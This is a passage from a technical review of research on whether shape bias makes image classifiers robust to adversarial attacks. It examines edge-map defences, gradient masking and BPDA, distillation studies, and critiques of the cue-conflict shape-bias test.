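The best evidence that shape helps a little comes from Li and colleagues' blends. They trained two networks in the same way on the same kind of pictures, so the networks differ mainly in whether the pictures were labelled by shape or by texture. The shape-labelled network had a PGD accuracy of 25.18% and the texture-labelled one 16.83%. With only one network of each kind, part of this difference could be chance. The effect is also small next to that of adversarial training. The network adversarially trained at an ℓ2 budget of 0.1 has the same shape bias as the shape-labelled one, 0.28, but a PGD accuracy of 53.76%.

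## Networks given edges or deprived of texture, and then attacked

A network trained on stylized images still receives every pixel of the image it classifies, including an attacker's small changes. Several researchers have instead extracted the edges and given the network little else. A small perturbation barely alters a strong outline, so a network given only outlines should be hard to fool, and some of these studies report large gains in robustness. Whether those gains are real depends mostly on the attack used to test them, because an edge detector can stop a gradient-based attack from working without making the network robust.

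### How an edge detector blocks gradients

Most of these studies use the Canny detector. It blurs the image slightly, measures how steeply the brightness changes at each pixel, and thins the result to narrow lines. It then applies thresholds to mark each pixel as edge (1) or not (0).

Suppose a simplified detector marks an edge wherever the brightness slope exceeds 100, and the slope at one pixel is 103. A tiny change to the image leaves the output at 1, so the derivative of the output is zero. If $e(x)$ is the edge map and $J_e(x)$ the matrix of its derivatives with respect to the pixels, the chain rule gives

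$$\nabla_x L = J_e(x)^{\top} \, \nabla_e L = 0$$

almost everywhere. PGD needs this gradient to choose a direction. When the gradient is zero, the attack stays at its random starting point, and the experiment measures accuracy under random noise. Yet an attacker who lowered the slope from 103 to 99 would erase the edge.

To find such changes, the attacker replaces the hard threshold with a smooth curve, for example

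$$\tilde{e}(m) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(m - 100)}}$$

where $m$ is the slope and $k$ sets how sharply the curve rises. Its derivative is positive everywhere, so it shows which pixel changes would weaken the edge. At each step, the attack runs the image through the real detector and classifier, and uses the smooth version only to calculate the gradient. This is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), and it makes the attack adaptive. It can still fail if the approximation is poor, so accuracy under BPDA is again only an upper bound.

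Random outputs cause a similar problem, because the gradient changes from one run to the next. The RobustBench leaderboard generally excludes classifiers with zero gradients or random outputs, because these defences often make gradient-based attacks harder without adding much robustness.

### Edge maps as the only input

In *Can Shape Structure Features Improve Model Robustness under Diverse Adversarial Settings?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2021) attacked their own defence, EdgeNetRob. It converts every image to an edge map and trains an ordinary classifier on the maps, without adversarial training. They found that the standard Canny edge detector was vulnerable to an adaptive attack, so they developed Robust Canny, which sets all brightness gradients below a chosen level to zero before the thinning and final thresholding.

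The detector measures slopes with the Sobel operator, which subtracts weighted pixel values on one side of a point from those on the other. The weights on each side add up to 4, so a sharp border between black and white gives a slope of 4 × 255 = 1,020. With an ℓ∞ budget of 25/255, an attacker can raise the values on one side by 25 and lower those on the other by 25, which changes the slope by up to 200. That is far too little to erase the black-and-white border, but it can erase real edges only slightly above the threshold and create false edges in flat areas if the threshold is low. More blurring and higher thresholds therefore make the detector more robust, but they also remove information that the classifier needs, as Sun and colleagues observed.

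At that budget of 25/255, they compared three detectors on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing with clear edges. The third detector, RCF, is itself a neural network. All figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Test | Canny | Robust Canny | RCF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 88.32 | 87.00 | 90.15 |
| FGSM | 66.98 | 79.03 | 50.07 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 54.07 | 78.53 | 3.37 |
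| PGD, 40 steps | 39.99 | 76.75 | 0.18 |

The classifier behind RCF also receives only edges, and it fails completely under attack. RCF is differentiable, so an attacker can use its gradients to alter the edge map. Removing texture therefore doesn't protect a classifier unless the edge map is also hard to change.

The plain Canny version lost another 14 points of accuracy when the attack went from 10 to 40 steps, so a longer attack might well lower it further. Robust Canny lost less than two points, which makes its result more convincing. But its extra thresholding could make the smooth approximation less accurate. To guard against this, Sun and colleagues also tested with SPSA, an attack that estimates a direction from the classifier's outputs and needs no gradients.

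Clothing on a plain background is a favourable case. The study also covers faces and CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet at 4/255. Sun and colleagues conclude that edges improve robustness but can reduce accuracy on clean images. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Machine Learning-Powered Networks* (2023) calls this reduction significant.

EdgeGANRob is a second version designed to recover some of the lost accuracy. It uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), an image generator trained against a second network that learns to tell generated images from real ones. The generator fills in colours and textures from the edge map, and the classifier works on the resulting picture. The generator is first trained to produce realistic images, then trained together with the classifier. EdgeGANRob raised clean accuracy on clothing and faces, where edges are clear, but barely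 helped on datasets with complicated edges. Because the generator receives only the edges, the texture it produces adds no information about the original image, and an attacker who changes the edges can change the texture too.

### Edges as an extra channel

In *Shape Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, Borji (2020) added an edge map to the photograph as an extra input channel. The method uses adversarial training, with equal weight on clean and attacked images. Before classifying a test image, the system discards the edge map it received and computes a new one from the possibly altered photograph.

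The table shows CIFAR-10 results in per cent for networks trained and attacked at the same ℓ∞ budget, with 40 steps of PGD. Each clean figure is for the network in the column to its right.

| Adversarially trained on | Clean | Attack at 8/255 | Clean | Attack at 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 80.7 | 45.0 | 31.6 | 5.6 |
| Photographs and edges, edge map left as attacked | 83.4 | 15.5 | 77.6 | 0.6 |
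| Photographs and edges, edge map recomputed | 83.4 | 66.1 | 77.6 | 39.2 |

At 8/255, adding edges appears to raise robust accuracy by 21 points and clean accuracy by almost three, although the last two rows describe the same networks. The attack alters both the photograph and the edge channel, and the defence then discards the altered edge channel. An attacker who knew this would leave that channel alone and change the photograph so that Canny produced a misleading edge map. The main experiments do not include such an attack.

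Other results also suggest that the attacks missed the defence's weak points. On MNIST at a budget of 64/255, an edge classifier trained without attacks kept 91.8% accuracy under single-step FGSM and 93.4% under 40-step PGD, although the longer attack should do at least as much damage. Borji attributes this to PGD disturbing the edges less than FGSM does, as one would expect of an attack that isn't aimed at them. In another MNIST test, at a budget of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the network with recomputed edges scored 98.6% both with and without the attack. Its accuracy was zero when the edge map was not recomputed.

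Borji ran two tests described as adaptive. In the first, he attacked a classifier that used a neural edge detector, then gave the altered images to the classifier that used Canny. In the second, he trained a network to imitate Canny and attacked that instead. Both attacks defeated the substitute system, but the altered images mostly failed to fool the real one. BPDA is stronger because it runs the real detector at every step, so each gradient reflects the edges that the real classifier currently receives. Both tests also used a classifier that receives only edges. Borji argues that the full system should be even harder to attack, but this is a prediction, and Sun and colleagues' result for plain Canny, 40% accuracy under BPDA, gives reason to doubt it.

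The size of the gain also depends on the training method. Borji repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment at 8/255 with two adversarial training methods that need less computation, and tested the networks with 10-step PGD. With "fast" training, which uses single-step attacks, adding edges raised robust accuracy from 38.1% to 41.6%. With "free" training, which updates the image and the network's weights from the same gradient calculation, robust accuracy rose from 44.9% to 45.2%. Both results are averages over three runs. Because the gain was 21 points in one set-up and 0.3 in another, it is hard to conclude that adding edges generally improves robustness by a large amount.

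On Fashion-MNIST, a network that Borji trained on images alone with fast training kept 69.6% accuracy under 50-step PGD at a budget of 0.1, or 25.5/255. Sun and colleagues' Robust Canny classifier did better, with 76.75% at nearly the same budget. The comparison is rough because Borji's network had trained for only three epochs and the two studies used different networks.

### Learning from edges without a detector in front

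A fairer test of whether relying on edges makes a network robust is to teach the network about edges but have it classify ordinary photographs, so that nothing blocks the gradient. Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026), in *The Shape of Events*, did this through distillation, in which a student network learns to reproduce a teacher's class probabilities. Their main teacher learned from the recordings of an event camera, which registers only changes in brightness and therefore responds strongly to contours. Another group had made the recordings by showing ImageNet photographs on a monitor, so every recording has a matching photograph.

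The student is a ResNet-34 that sees only the photographs. Its loss combines the correct label with the teacher's answer:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\, L_{\text{CE}} + \alpha T^2 L_{\text{KL}}$$

$L_{\text{CE}}$ is the ordinary classification loss, $L_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, and $T = 3$ softens both sets of probabilities. The main student used $\alpha = 0.2$, and another learned only from the teacher ($\alpha = 1$). For comparison, Kihara and colleagues trained a student whose teacher had learned from Canny edge maps, and several networks without a teacher, including one trained adversarially at 8/255 with ten PGD steps.

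They attacked all of them with ten-step PGD at ℓ∞ budgets of up to 1/255 and reported the area under each accuracy curve. The last column shows the average accuracy between budgets of 0 and 1/255, calculated by multiplying their published areas by 2.55, assuming that accuracy is in per cent and the budget is a fraction of the pixel range.

| Training of the ResNet-34 | Clean accuracy (%) | Shape bias | Average accuracy up to 1/255 (%) |
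|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73.9 | 0.212 | 16 |
| Event-camera teacher and labels | 69.7 | 0.375 | 23 |
| Event-camera teacher only | 53.5 | 0.487 | 23 |
| Canny teacher and labels | 71.2 | 0.270 | 19 |
| Stylized images and photographs | 72.2 | 0.428 | 17 |
| Random noise | 74.4 | 0.258 | 29 |
| Adversarial, 8/255 | 66.0 | 0.572 | 61 |

The event-camera teacher raised average robustness by about seven points, and the Canny teacher raised it by about three. Random noise raised it more than either teacher did, with a much smaller change in shape bias. Stylized images doubled the shape bias but barely affected robustness. The adversarially trained network was far more robust than any of these.

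Even the modest gain from the event camera depends on a weak baseline. It disappeared when Kihara and colleagues retrained the standard network and the main student for 300 epochs with heavier image augmentation. Average PGD accuracy over budgets of 0.25/255, 0.5/255 and 1/255 was 16.65% for the standard network and 16.30% for the student, and the student was six points less accurate under FGSM. With the original training, the student beat the standard network in 19 of 30 combinations of architecture, attack and budget. Most of the exceptions came from the two largest architectures. On one of these, ConvNeXt-Base, the student's PGD accuracy at 0.25/255 was 15.6 points lower than the standard network's.

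Kihara and colleagues limit their claims to budgets of up to 1/255 and say that all models collapse beyond that. "All models" can hardly include the adversarially trained network, which was trained at a budget of 8/255.

### Style transfer for street scenes

Semantic segmentation assigns a class, such as "road" or "person", to every pixel of an image. In *Transferring Styles for Reduced Texture Bias and Improved Robustness in Semantic Segmentation*, Hamscher, Heinert and colleagues (2025) divided each training image into random cells and gave each cell the style of a different painting. The texture then changes abruptly at places unrelated to the objects, so the network can't use it to find their borders. The researchers trained a convolutional network, DeepLabV3+, and a transformer, SegFormer, on Cityscapes, a set of German street scenes.

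Cue-conflict images have one shape and one texture each, which doesn't suit scenes with many objects. Hamscher and colleagues therefore used a measure from *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition for Image Classification*. They tested each network on images with the texture smoothed away but the edges kept, and on images cut into cells and filled with random pieces of the scene. The score for each test, $Q_{\text{shape}}$ and $Q_{\text{texture}}$, is the average overlap between the predicted and true regions. Dividing by typical scores $S$ and $T$ puts the two on a common scale:

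$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{Q_{\text{shape}}/S}{Q_{\text{shape}}/S + Q_{\text{texture}}/T}$$

Training DeepLabV3+ with 16 stylized cells per image raised this score from 0.48 to 0.79 and lowered the overlap on ordinary street scenes from 74.4% to 63.4%. Training SegFormer with one style per image raised the score from 0.65 to 0.81.

Hamscher and colleagues then attacked the networks with FGSM at strengths from 2 to 32, presumably in steps on the 256-level scale. Relative to their accuracy on unaltered images, networks trained on stylized images did up to 58% better than those trained on the originals. The researchers attribute this to increased shape bias, but their own ranking of the networks doesn't fit that explanation. The networks trained on texture-smoothed images had the highest shape bias, 0.82 to 0.86, and were the least robust. The most robust convolutional networks had trained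 on images with only a quarter or half of the cells stylized, and their shape bias was 0.61 and 0.66.

The attack is also questionable. SegFormer networks trained on stylized images dropped to about 80% of their normal accuracy at the weakest setting and then hardly declined, even when the budget was 16 times as large. In the targeted version, which pushes pixel predictions towards the least likely class, relative accuracy sometimes rose with the budget. Hamscher and colleagues suggest the attack may be overshooting. A reliable attack can't become less effective as its budget grows. The study used only a single-step attack and included no adversarially trained networks for comparison, so it gives little reason to think the gain would survive PGD.

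### Texture removal, infant vision and image-text training

Informative Dropout, which Shi and colleagues proposed in 2020, randomly switches off neurons inside the network during training. It is more likely to switch off the neurons for a small patch that resembles its neighbours, as patches of fur or grass do. A patch that contains an edge usually differs from its surroundings, so its neurons tend to stay on. Shi and colleagues report better robustness to attack. Like stylized training, however, the procedure does not penalise a strong response to tiny changes near an edge. If the dropout remained active during an attack, the attacker would have to average the gradient over many random draws. Otherwise, the randomness could make the network look more robust than it is.

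*Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* also reports stronger resistance to attack. Its training images imitate what people see from infancy to adulthood, so they are blurred, faint and almost colourless at first and gradually become sharper. Early blur could plausibly make a network rely less on faint, fine detail. But the training doesn't involve searching for the image changes that harm the network most, so an advantage over ordinary training against small perturbations wouldn't show that the network can withstand the larger ones used in adversarial training.

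Shape bias can also increase without any special treatment. *Evolution of Low-Level and Texture Human-CLIP Alignment* (Hernández-Cámara, Jaén-Lorites et al., 2025) followed an open version of CLIP through 65 epochs of training. For each cue-conflict image, the model had to choose between a text naming the shape and one naming the texture. Texture answers peaked early in training and then declined, as did the accuracy lost to random noise. The two curves had a correlation of 0.62. Many properties of a model improve together during training, so the correlation doesn't show that using shape makes a model robust. The researchers also didn't test adversarial attacks.

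### The attack results side by side

The table lists the main results alongside those of an adversarially trained network at the same budget, where one exists. The Fashion-MNIST figures come from two studies, and the segmentation study uses its own measure of shape bias.

| Method and dataset | Shape bias | Attack | Accuracy under attack (%) | Adversarially trained network (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
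| Sun and colleagues: Canny edges only, Fashion-MNIST | – | Adaptive PGD, 40 steps, 25/255 | 40.0 | 69.6 (at 25.5/255) |
| Sun and colleagues: Robust Canny edges only, Fashion-MNIST | – | Adaptive PGD, 40 steps, 25/255 | 76.8 | 69.6 (at 25.5/255) |
| Borji: photographs and edges with adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | – | PGD, 40 steps, 8/255, not adaptive | 66.1 | 45.0 |
| Borji: the same with "free" adversarial training | – | PGD, 10 steps, 8/255, not adaptive | 45.2 | 44.9 |
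| Kihara and colleagues: event-camera teacher, ImageNet | 0.375 | PGD, 10 steps, average up to 1/255 | 23 | 61 |
| Kihara and colleagues: Canny teacher, ImageNet | 0.270 | PGD, 10 steps, average up to 1/255 | 19 | 61 |
| Hamscher and colleagues: DeepLabV3+ with 16 stylized cells, Cityscapes | 0.79 | FGSM, strengths 2 to 32 | Above the standard network | – |

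## Whether the cue-conflict score measures the use of shape

Most shape scores for adversarially trained networks come from one set of 1,280 pictures, which Geirhos and colleagues blended by style transfer. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026), by Kim and colleagues, disputes that these pictures and the shape-bias ratio measure how much a network uses shape. On their replacement test, adversarial training no longer seems to increase the use of shape.

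### Objections to the pictures and the ratio

Kim and colleagues first object that style transfer mixes shape and texture. The texture source for a chair or a bottle is a picture filled with chairs or bottles, so some of their contours can survive in the blended image. A network that recognises such a contour has used shape, but the test records a texture answer.

Style transfer also doesn't control how clear each cue is, so one cue often dominates the picture. Kim and colleagues measured this in an online survey with 88 participants. Twenty-two named both the shape and the texture of cue-conflict images, and the other 66 classified the new images, which contain only one cue each. The table gives agreement as Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 if all participants give the same answers and 0 if they agree no more than expected by chance.

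| Images | Shape: accuracy | Shape: agreement | Texture: accuracy | Texture: agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue-conflict | 0.78 | about 0.73 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| Kim and colleagues' | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.87 | about 0.80 |

People could identify fewer than half of the cue-conflict textures. The comparison somewhat favours the new images, because Kim and colleagues chose classes that are easy to recognise and asked for only one answer per image. But it suggests that people's shape bias is very high on the original test partly because they can't name some of the textures.

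The third objection is that the ratio ignores how many images a network recognises. A network that gives shape answers for 8% of images and texture answers for 2% has the same shape bias, 0.8, as one that gives 80% and 20%. Kim and colleagues show that this can be misleading. When they reduced the weights of ResNets from 32 bits to as few as 2, the networks became less accurate, but their shape bias on cue-conflict images rose. On the new test, the networks got worse at recognising both shapes and textures.

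Finally, the test allows only 16 categories as answers. If a network's first choice is "jigsaw puzzle" but its best choice among the 16 is "bear", the test records "bear".

### One cue per picture

The replacement has 20 classes. Ten have a distinctive shape, such as hourglass and iPod, and ten have a distinctive surface, such as strawberry, cheetah and dishrag. To make a shape image, Kim and colleagues cut out the object, blur its interior and draw the remaining contours as white lines on black. For a texture image, they rearrange patches taken from inside the object, away from its border.

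They score each cue by the mean reciprocal rank of the correct label among all the network's labels:

$$\text{shape sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{r_i}$$

Here $r_i$ is the position of the correct label when the network's labels are in order of score. Suppose the correct label comes 1st, 2nd, 4th and 20th on four shape images. The sensitivity is (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.05)/4 = 0.45, whereas plain accuracy would be 0.25. Texture sensitivity is the same average over the texture images. Kim and colleagues keep a ratio as well, which they call shape preference:

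$$\text{shape preference} = \frac{\text{shape sensitivity}}{\text{shape sensitivity} + \text{texture sensitivity}}$$

A standard ResNet-50 has a shape sensitivity of 0.563 and a texture sensitivity of 0.568, so its shape preference is 0.563/1.131 ≈ 0.50, compared with a shape bias of 0.22 on the cue-conflict test. A shape preference of 0.50 doesn't mean that the network uses the two cues equally, because the ratio also depends on the images. The shape images show hourglasses and the texture images show strawberries, and harder textures would raise the ratio without any change in the network. Differences in shape preference between networks are therefore more informative than the value for a single network.

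The test does seem to require more than local detail. A network restricted to patches of 9 × 9 pixels has a shape sensitivity of only 0.05, although its texture sensitivity is 0.72.

### The adversarially trained networks on the new test

Kim and colleagues tested 32 ResNet-50s, 12 of them adversarially trained. The shape preferences below are derived from the sensitivities they published. The last column shows the shape bias they measured on cue-conflict images with the usual 16 categories.

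| Training budget | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity | Shape preference | Cue-conflict shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard) | 0.563 | 0.568 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| ℓ2 0.05 | 0.665 | 0.547 | 0.55 | 0.27 |
| ℓ2 0.1 | 0.507 | 0.548 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| ℓ2 0.25 | 0.570 | 0.531 | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| ℓ2 0.5 | 0.507 | 0.548 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| ℓ2 1 | 0.536 | 0.541 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| ℓ2 3 | 0.492 | 0.498 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
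| ℓ2 5 | 0.429 | 0.503 | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| ℓ∞ 0.5/255 | 0.602 | 0.538 | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| ℓ∞ 1/255 | 0.558 | 0.538 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| ℓ∞ 2/255 | 0.524 | 0.509 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| ℓ∞ 4/255 | 0.496 | 0.514 | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| ℓ∞ 8/255 | 0.527 | 0.504 | 0.51 | 0.74 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that adversarial training doesn't increase the use of either cue, though they note that it seems to produce the strongest use of texture if judged by the preference ratio alone. The ratio can move towards texture while the use of texture falls, provided the use of shape falls by a larger proportion. The network trained at an ℓ2 budget of 5 was 24% less sensitive to shape than the standard network and 12% less sensitive to texture. Its shape preference fell to 0.46, the lowest of all 32 networks.

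However, only six of the 12 adversarially trained networks lean towards texture, with a shape preference below 0.5. The other six are above 0.5. The average across all 12 is 0.50, and Kim and colleagues found no significant difference from the standard network (p = 0.489).

The claim about sensitivity also has exceptions. Texture sensitivity is lower than the standard network's at every budget, but shape sensitivity is clearly higher at the two weakest budgets, ℓ2 0.05 and ℓ∞ 0.5/255. Shape sensitivity drops from 0.665 to 0.507 between ℓ2 budgets of 0.05 and 0.1, which are both tiny. The table has only one network per budget, so this drop may reflect variation between training runs, and if it does, smaller differences in the table mean little. The standard network also comes from a different source than the adversarially trained ones, so other details of training may explain part of the difference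 between them.

Another problem with treating this result as evidence against the shift is how Kim and colleagues validated their test. They checked whether it agreed with their expectations for each training method. They expected adversarial training to have no effect, because adversarial examples look almost the same as the originals in both shape and texture, so finding no effect counted as a success for the test. But that expectation is open to question, since Zhang and Zhu, and Chen and colleagues, had found signs of a shift without using the cue-conflict ratio.

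The result also depends on the choice of classes. When Kim and colleagues used classes with less distinctive shapes and surfaces, adversarial training changed the preference significantly (p = 0.006), while methods designed to promote the use of shape did not. They take this as a reason to avoid such classes. The finding could equally mean that the effect of adversarial training varies with the object.

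### Why the two tests disagree

Gavrikov and colleagues found in 2023 that adversarial training raised ResNet-50's shape accuracy on cue-conflict images from 17.4% to about 44%. The new test shows no such gain. A difference in attack budget can't explain this, because both studies used networks from Salman and colleagues' 2020 release, including those trained at an ℓ2 budget of 3 and an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255.

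Restricting the answers to 16 categories doesn't explain the high shape bias either. Kim and colleagues also scored the cue-conflict images with all 1,000 answers allowed. The standard network's shape bias fell from 0.22 to 0.18, but that of the network trained at an ℓ2 budget of 3 rose from 0.69 to 0.86. At 4/255 it rose from 0.64 to 0.83. The restriction therefore made the difference between standard and adversarially trained networks look smaller. (These higher ratios might rest on few images, so they don't show that shape accuracy would rise too.)

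The larger number of possible labels could still lower the sensitivities on the new images. Choosing the right label from 1,000 is harder than choosing from 16 broad categories, and adversarially trained networks are less accurate on ImageNet in general. Dividing shape sensitivity by clean accuracy gives 0.74 for the standard network and 0.78 for the one trained at an ℓ2 budget of 3. This correction is crude because the two measures have different scales, but it suggests that the apparent loss of shape sensitivity may be mostly a loss of general accuracy.

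Differences between the test images probably explain much of the disagreement. Kim and colleagues' shape images are line drawings. In the 2023 tests, adversarial training hardly changed the accuracy of ResNet-50 or WideResNet-50-2 on edge drawings, even with only 16 categories. It improved ResNet-50's accuracy much more on silhouettes and, in Chen and colleagues' tests, on black-and-white images.

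Adversarial training seems to help networks recognize filled shapes that contrast strongly with the background and shapes paired with a conflicting texture, but it hardly helps with thin contours alone. In a cue-conflict image, a network can give more shape answers because texture influences it less. This changes what determines its answers, even if the network is no better at recognizing an object from its outline.

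To separate the effect of the pictures from that of the scoring, a further study could apply the rank-based score to cue-conflict images and restrict the answers on the line drawings to a few broad categories.

### Suppressing one cue at a time

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute that standard networks have this bias. They argue that a cue conflict shows which cue is more conspicuous, whereas a network's reliance on a cue is the accuracy it loses without that cue. They also object that the texture in cue-conflict images covers more area than the shape, because it fills the background as well as the object. The people tested on these images answered by clicking on icons that showed silhouettes, which may have drawn their attention to shape.

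Burgert and colleagues took 50 photographs from each of 16 categories and altered them in four ways. They shuffled patches in a 3 × 3 grid to disrupt the overall shape and in a 6 × 6 grid to disrupt local shape as well. To reduce texture, they used a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but mostly spares strong edges. The fourth alteration removed colour. Twenty people took the same test, choosing from written category names instead of icons. The table gives accuracy relative to that on unaltered photographs, in per cent. (An appendix presents the same figures as plain accuracy, but this makes little difference because every score on the originals was above 90%.)

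| Observer | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, newer recipe | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| CLIP, transformer | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The basic ResNet-50 lost about a fifth of its accuracy when the texture was smoothed, but nearly three-quarters under the finer shuffle. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape, and that better training can reduce this reliance. Across all of ImageNet, accuracy fell more under the finer shuffle than under smoothing for 88% of classes. The exceptions included zebra, corn and stone wall, which have distinctive surfaces.

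The size of these losses depends on how thoroughly each alteration removes its cue. Burgert and colleagues found that the bilateral filter left about half of the fine detail and local contrast, whereas the 6 × 6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the edge structure. The network may have kept its accuracy after smoothing because enough texture remained. The experiment makes it hard to argue that standard networks use only texture, but it can't rank the two cues precisely.

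Burgert and colleagues ran the suppression test on 12 networks, none of them adversarially trained. Kim and colleagues later ran it on their own 12 adversarially trained networks and found a statistically significant change in preference (p ≈ 0.000002). The change is probably towards shape, because earlier studies found that coarse shuffling hurts adversarially trained networks more than standard ones. If so, a test without style transfer or conflicting classes also detects the shift.

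### Texture in the background

Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022) tested the objection about the background in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*. Experiments with children usually show a textured object on a plain background, so Tartaglini and colleagues faded the texture around the object in the original cue-conflict images to white in six steps.

They also replaced classification with a comparison of three images: a reference image, one with the same shape and one with the same texture. The test takes each image's features from the network's second-to-last layer and records a shape choice if the reference's features are closer to those of the same-shape image than to those of the same-texture image. No trials have to be discarded, and guessing gives a score of 50%.

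With the full background texture, a standard ResNet-50 chose shape only 2% of the time. With a white background, it chose shape slightly more often than texture, and transformers chose shape 70% to 80% of the time. Every network's shape score rose as the background faded. Tartaglini and colleagues found a very similar pattern when they used the original classification method on the networks trained with labels, so the new comparison didn't cause the pattern in those networks.

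Even untrained ResNet-50s with random weights mostly chose shape. In this experiment, the reference and its shape match occupied the same pixels, so a network could match them without recognising anything. When Tartaglini and colleagues moved the objects to random positions, all the networks still chose shape more often than chance. But with unfamiliar shapes and textures, the scores were lower, and some networks chose texture more often than shape when the objects were large.

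A white background removes competing texture and also gives the object a sharp outline, so the experiment doesn't show which change matters more. The distinction is especially relevant to adversarially trained networks, which seem to need strong contrast, but Tartaglini and colleagues tested none. Kim and colleagues found no significant effect of adversarial training on this benchmark (p = 0.469). They also found no significant effect for the four other groups of training methods, including those meant to promote the use of shape, so the benchmark may not be sensitive enough to detect one.

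### A defence of texture bias

Kayyam (2026) defends the original finding in a conference paper, *Position*, which compares conflict and suppression tests using simple, tightly controlled images. Standard convolutional networks consistently classified images by texture rather than overall shape when the two conflicted, even when the shape was clearly available. Kayyam concedes that the cue-conflict test also has a confound, and attributes much of the disagreement in the literature to such methodological flaws.

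His account is closer to Burgert and colleagues' than the papers' titles suggest. He argues that apparent evidence for shape bias usually comes from local fragments of an object rather than the arrangement of its parts. Burgert and colleagues also find that networks depend on local structure, but they call it shape. A network that identifies a cat by an ear and an eye would support either paper, depending on whether an isolated ear counts as shape.

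Kayyam also claims that texture bias is rooted in the architecture and that more data or augmentation won't remove it. The results for adversarially trained networks and networks trained on stylized images are hard to reconcile with this, because the same ResNet-50 gives mostly texture answers after one kind of training and mostly shape answers after another. He could still be right if those shape answers also come from fragments. Cue-conflict scores can't rule that out, since an image that keeps the whole outline of a cat also keeps its ears.

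Researchers still use the test, but some now interpret it more cautiously. Kihara and colleagues describe the higher shape bias of their edge-taught networks as a change in preference, and do not claim that the networks rely strictly less on texture. They also shuffled image patches and found that these networks lost accuracy more steeply than the standard network as the patches got smaller.
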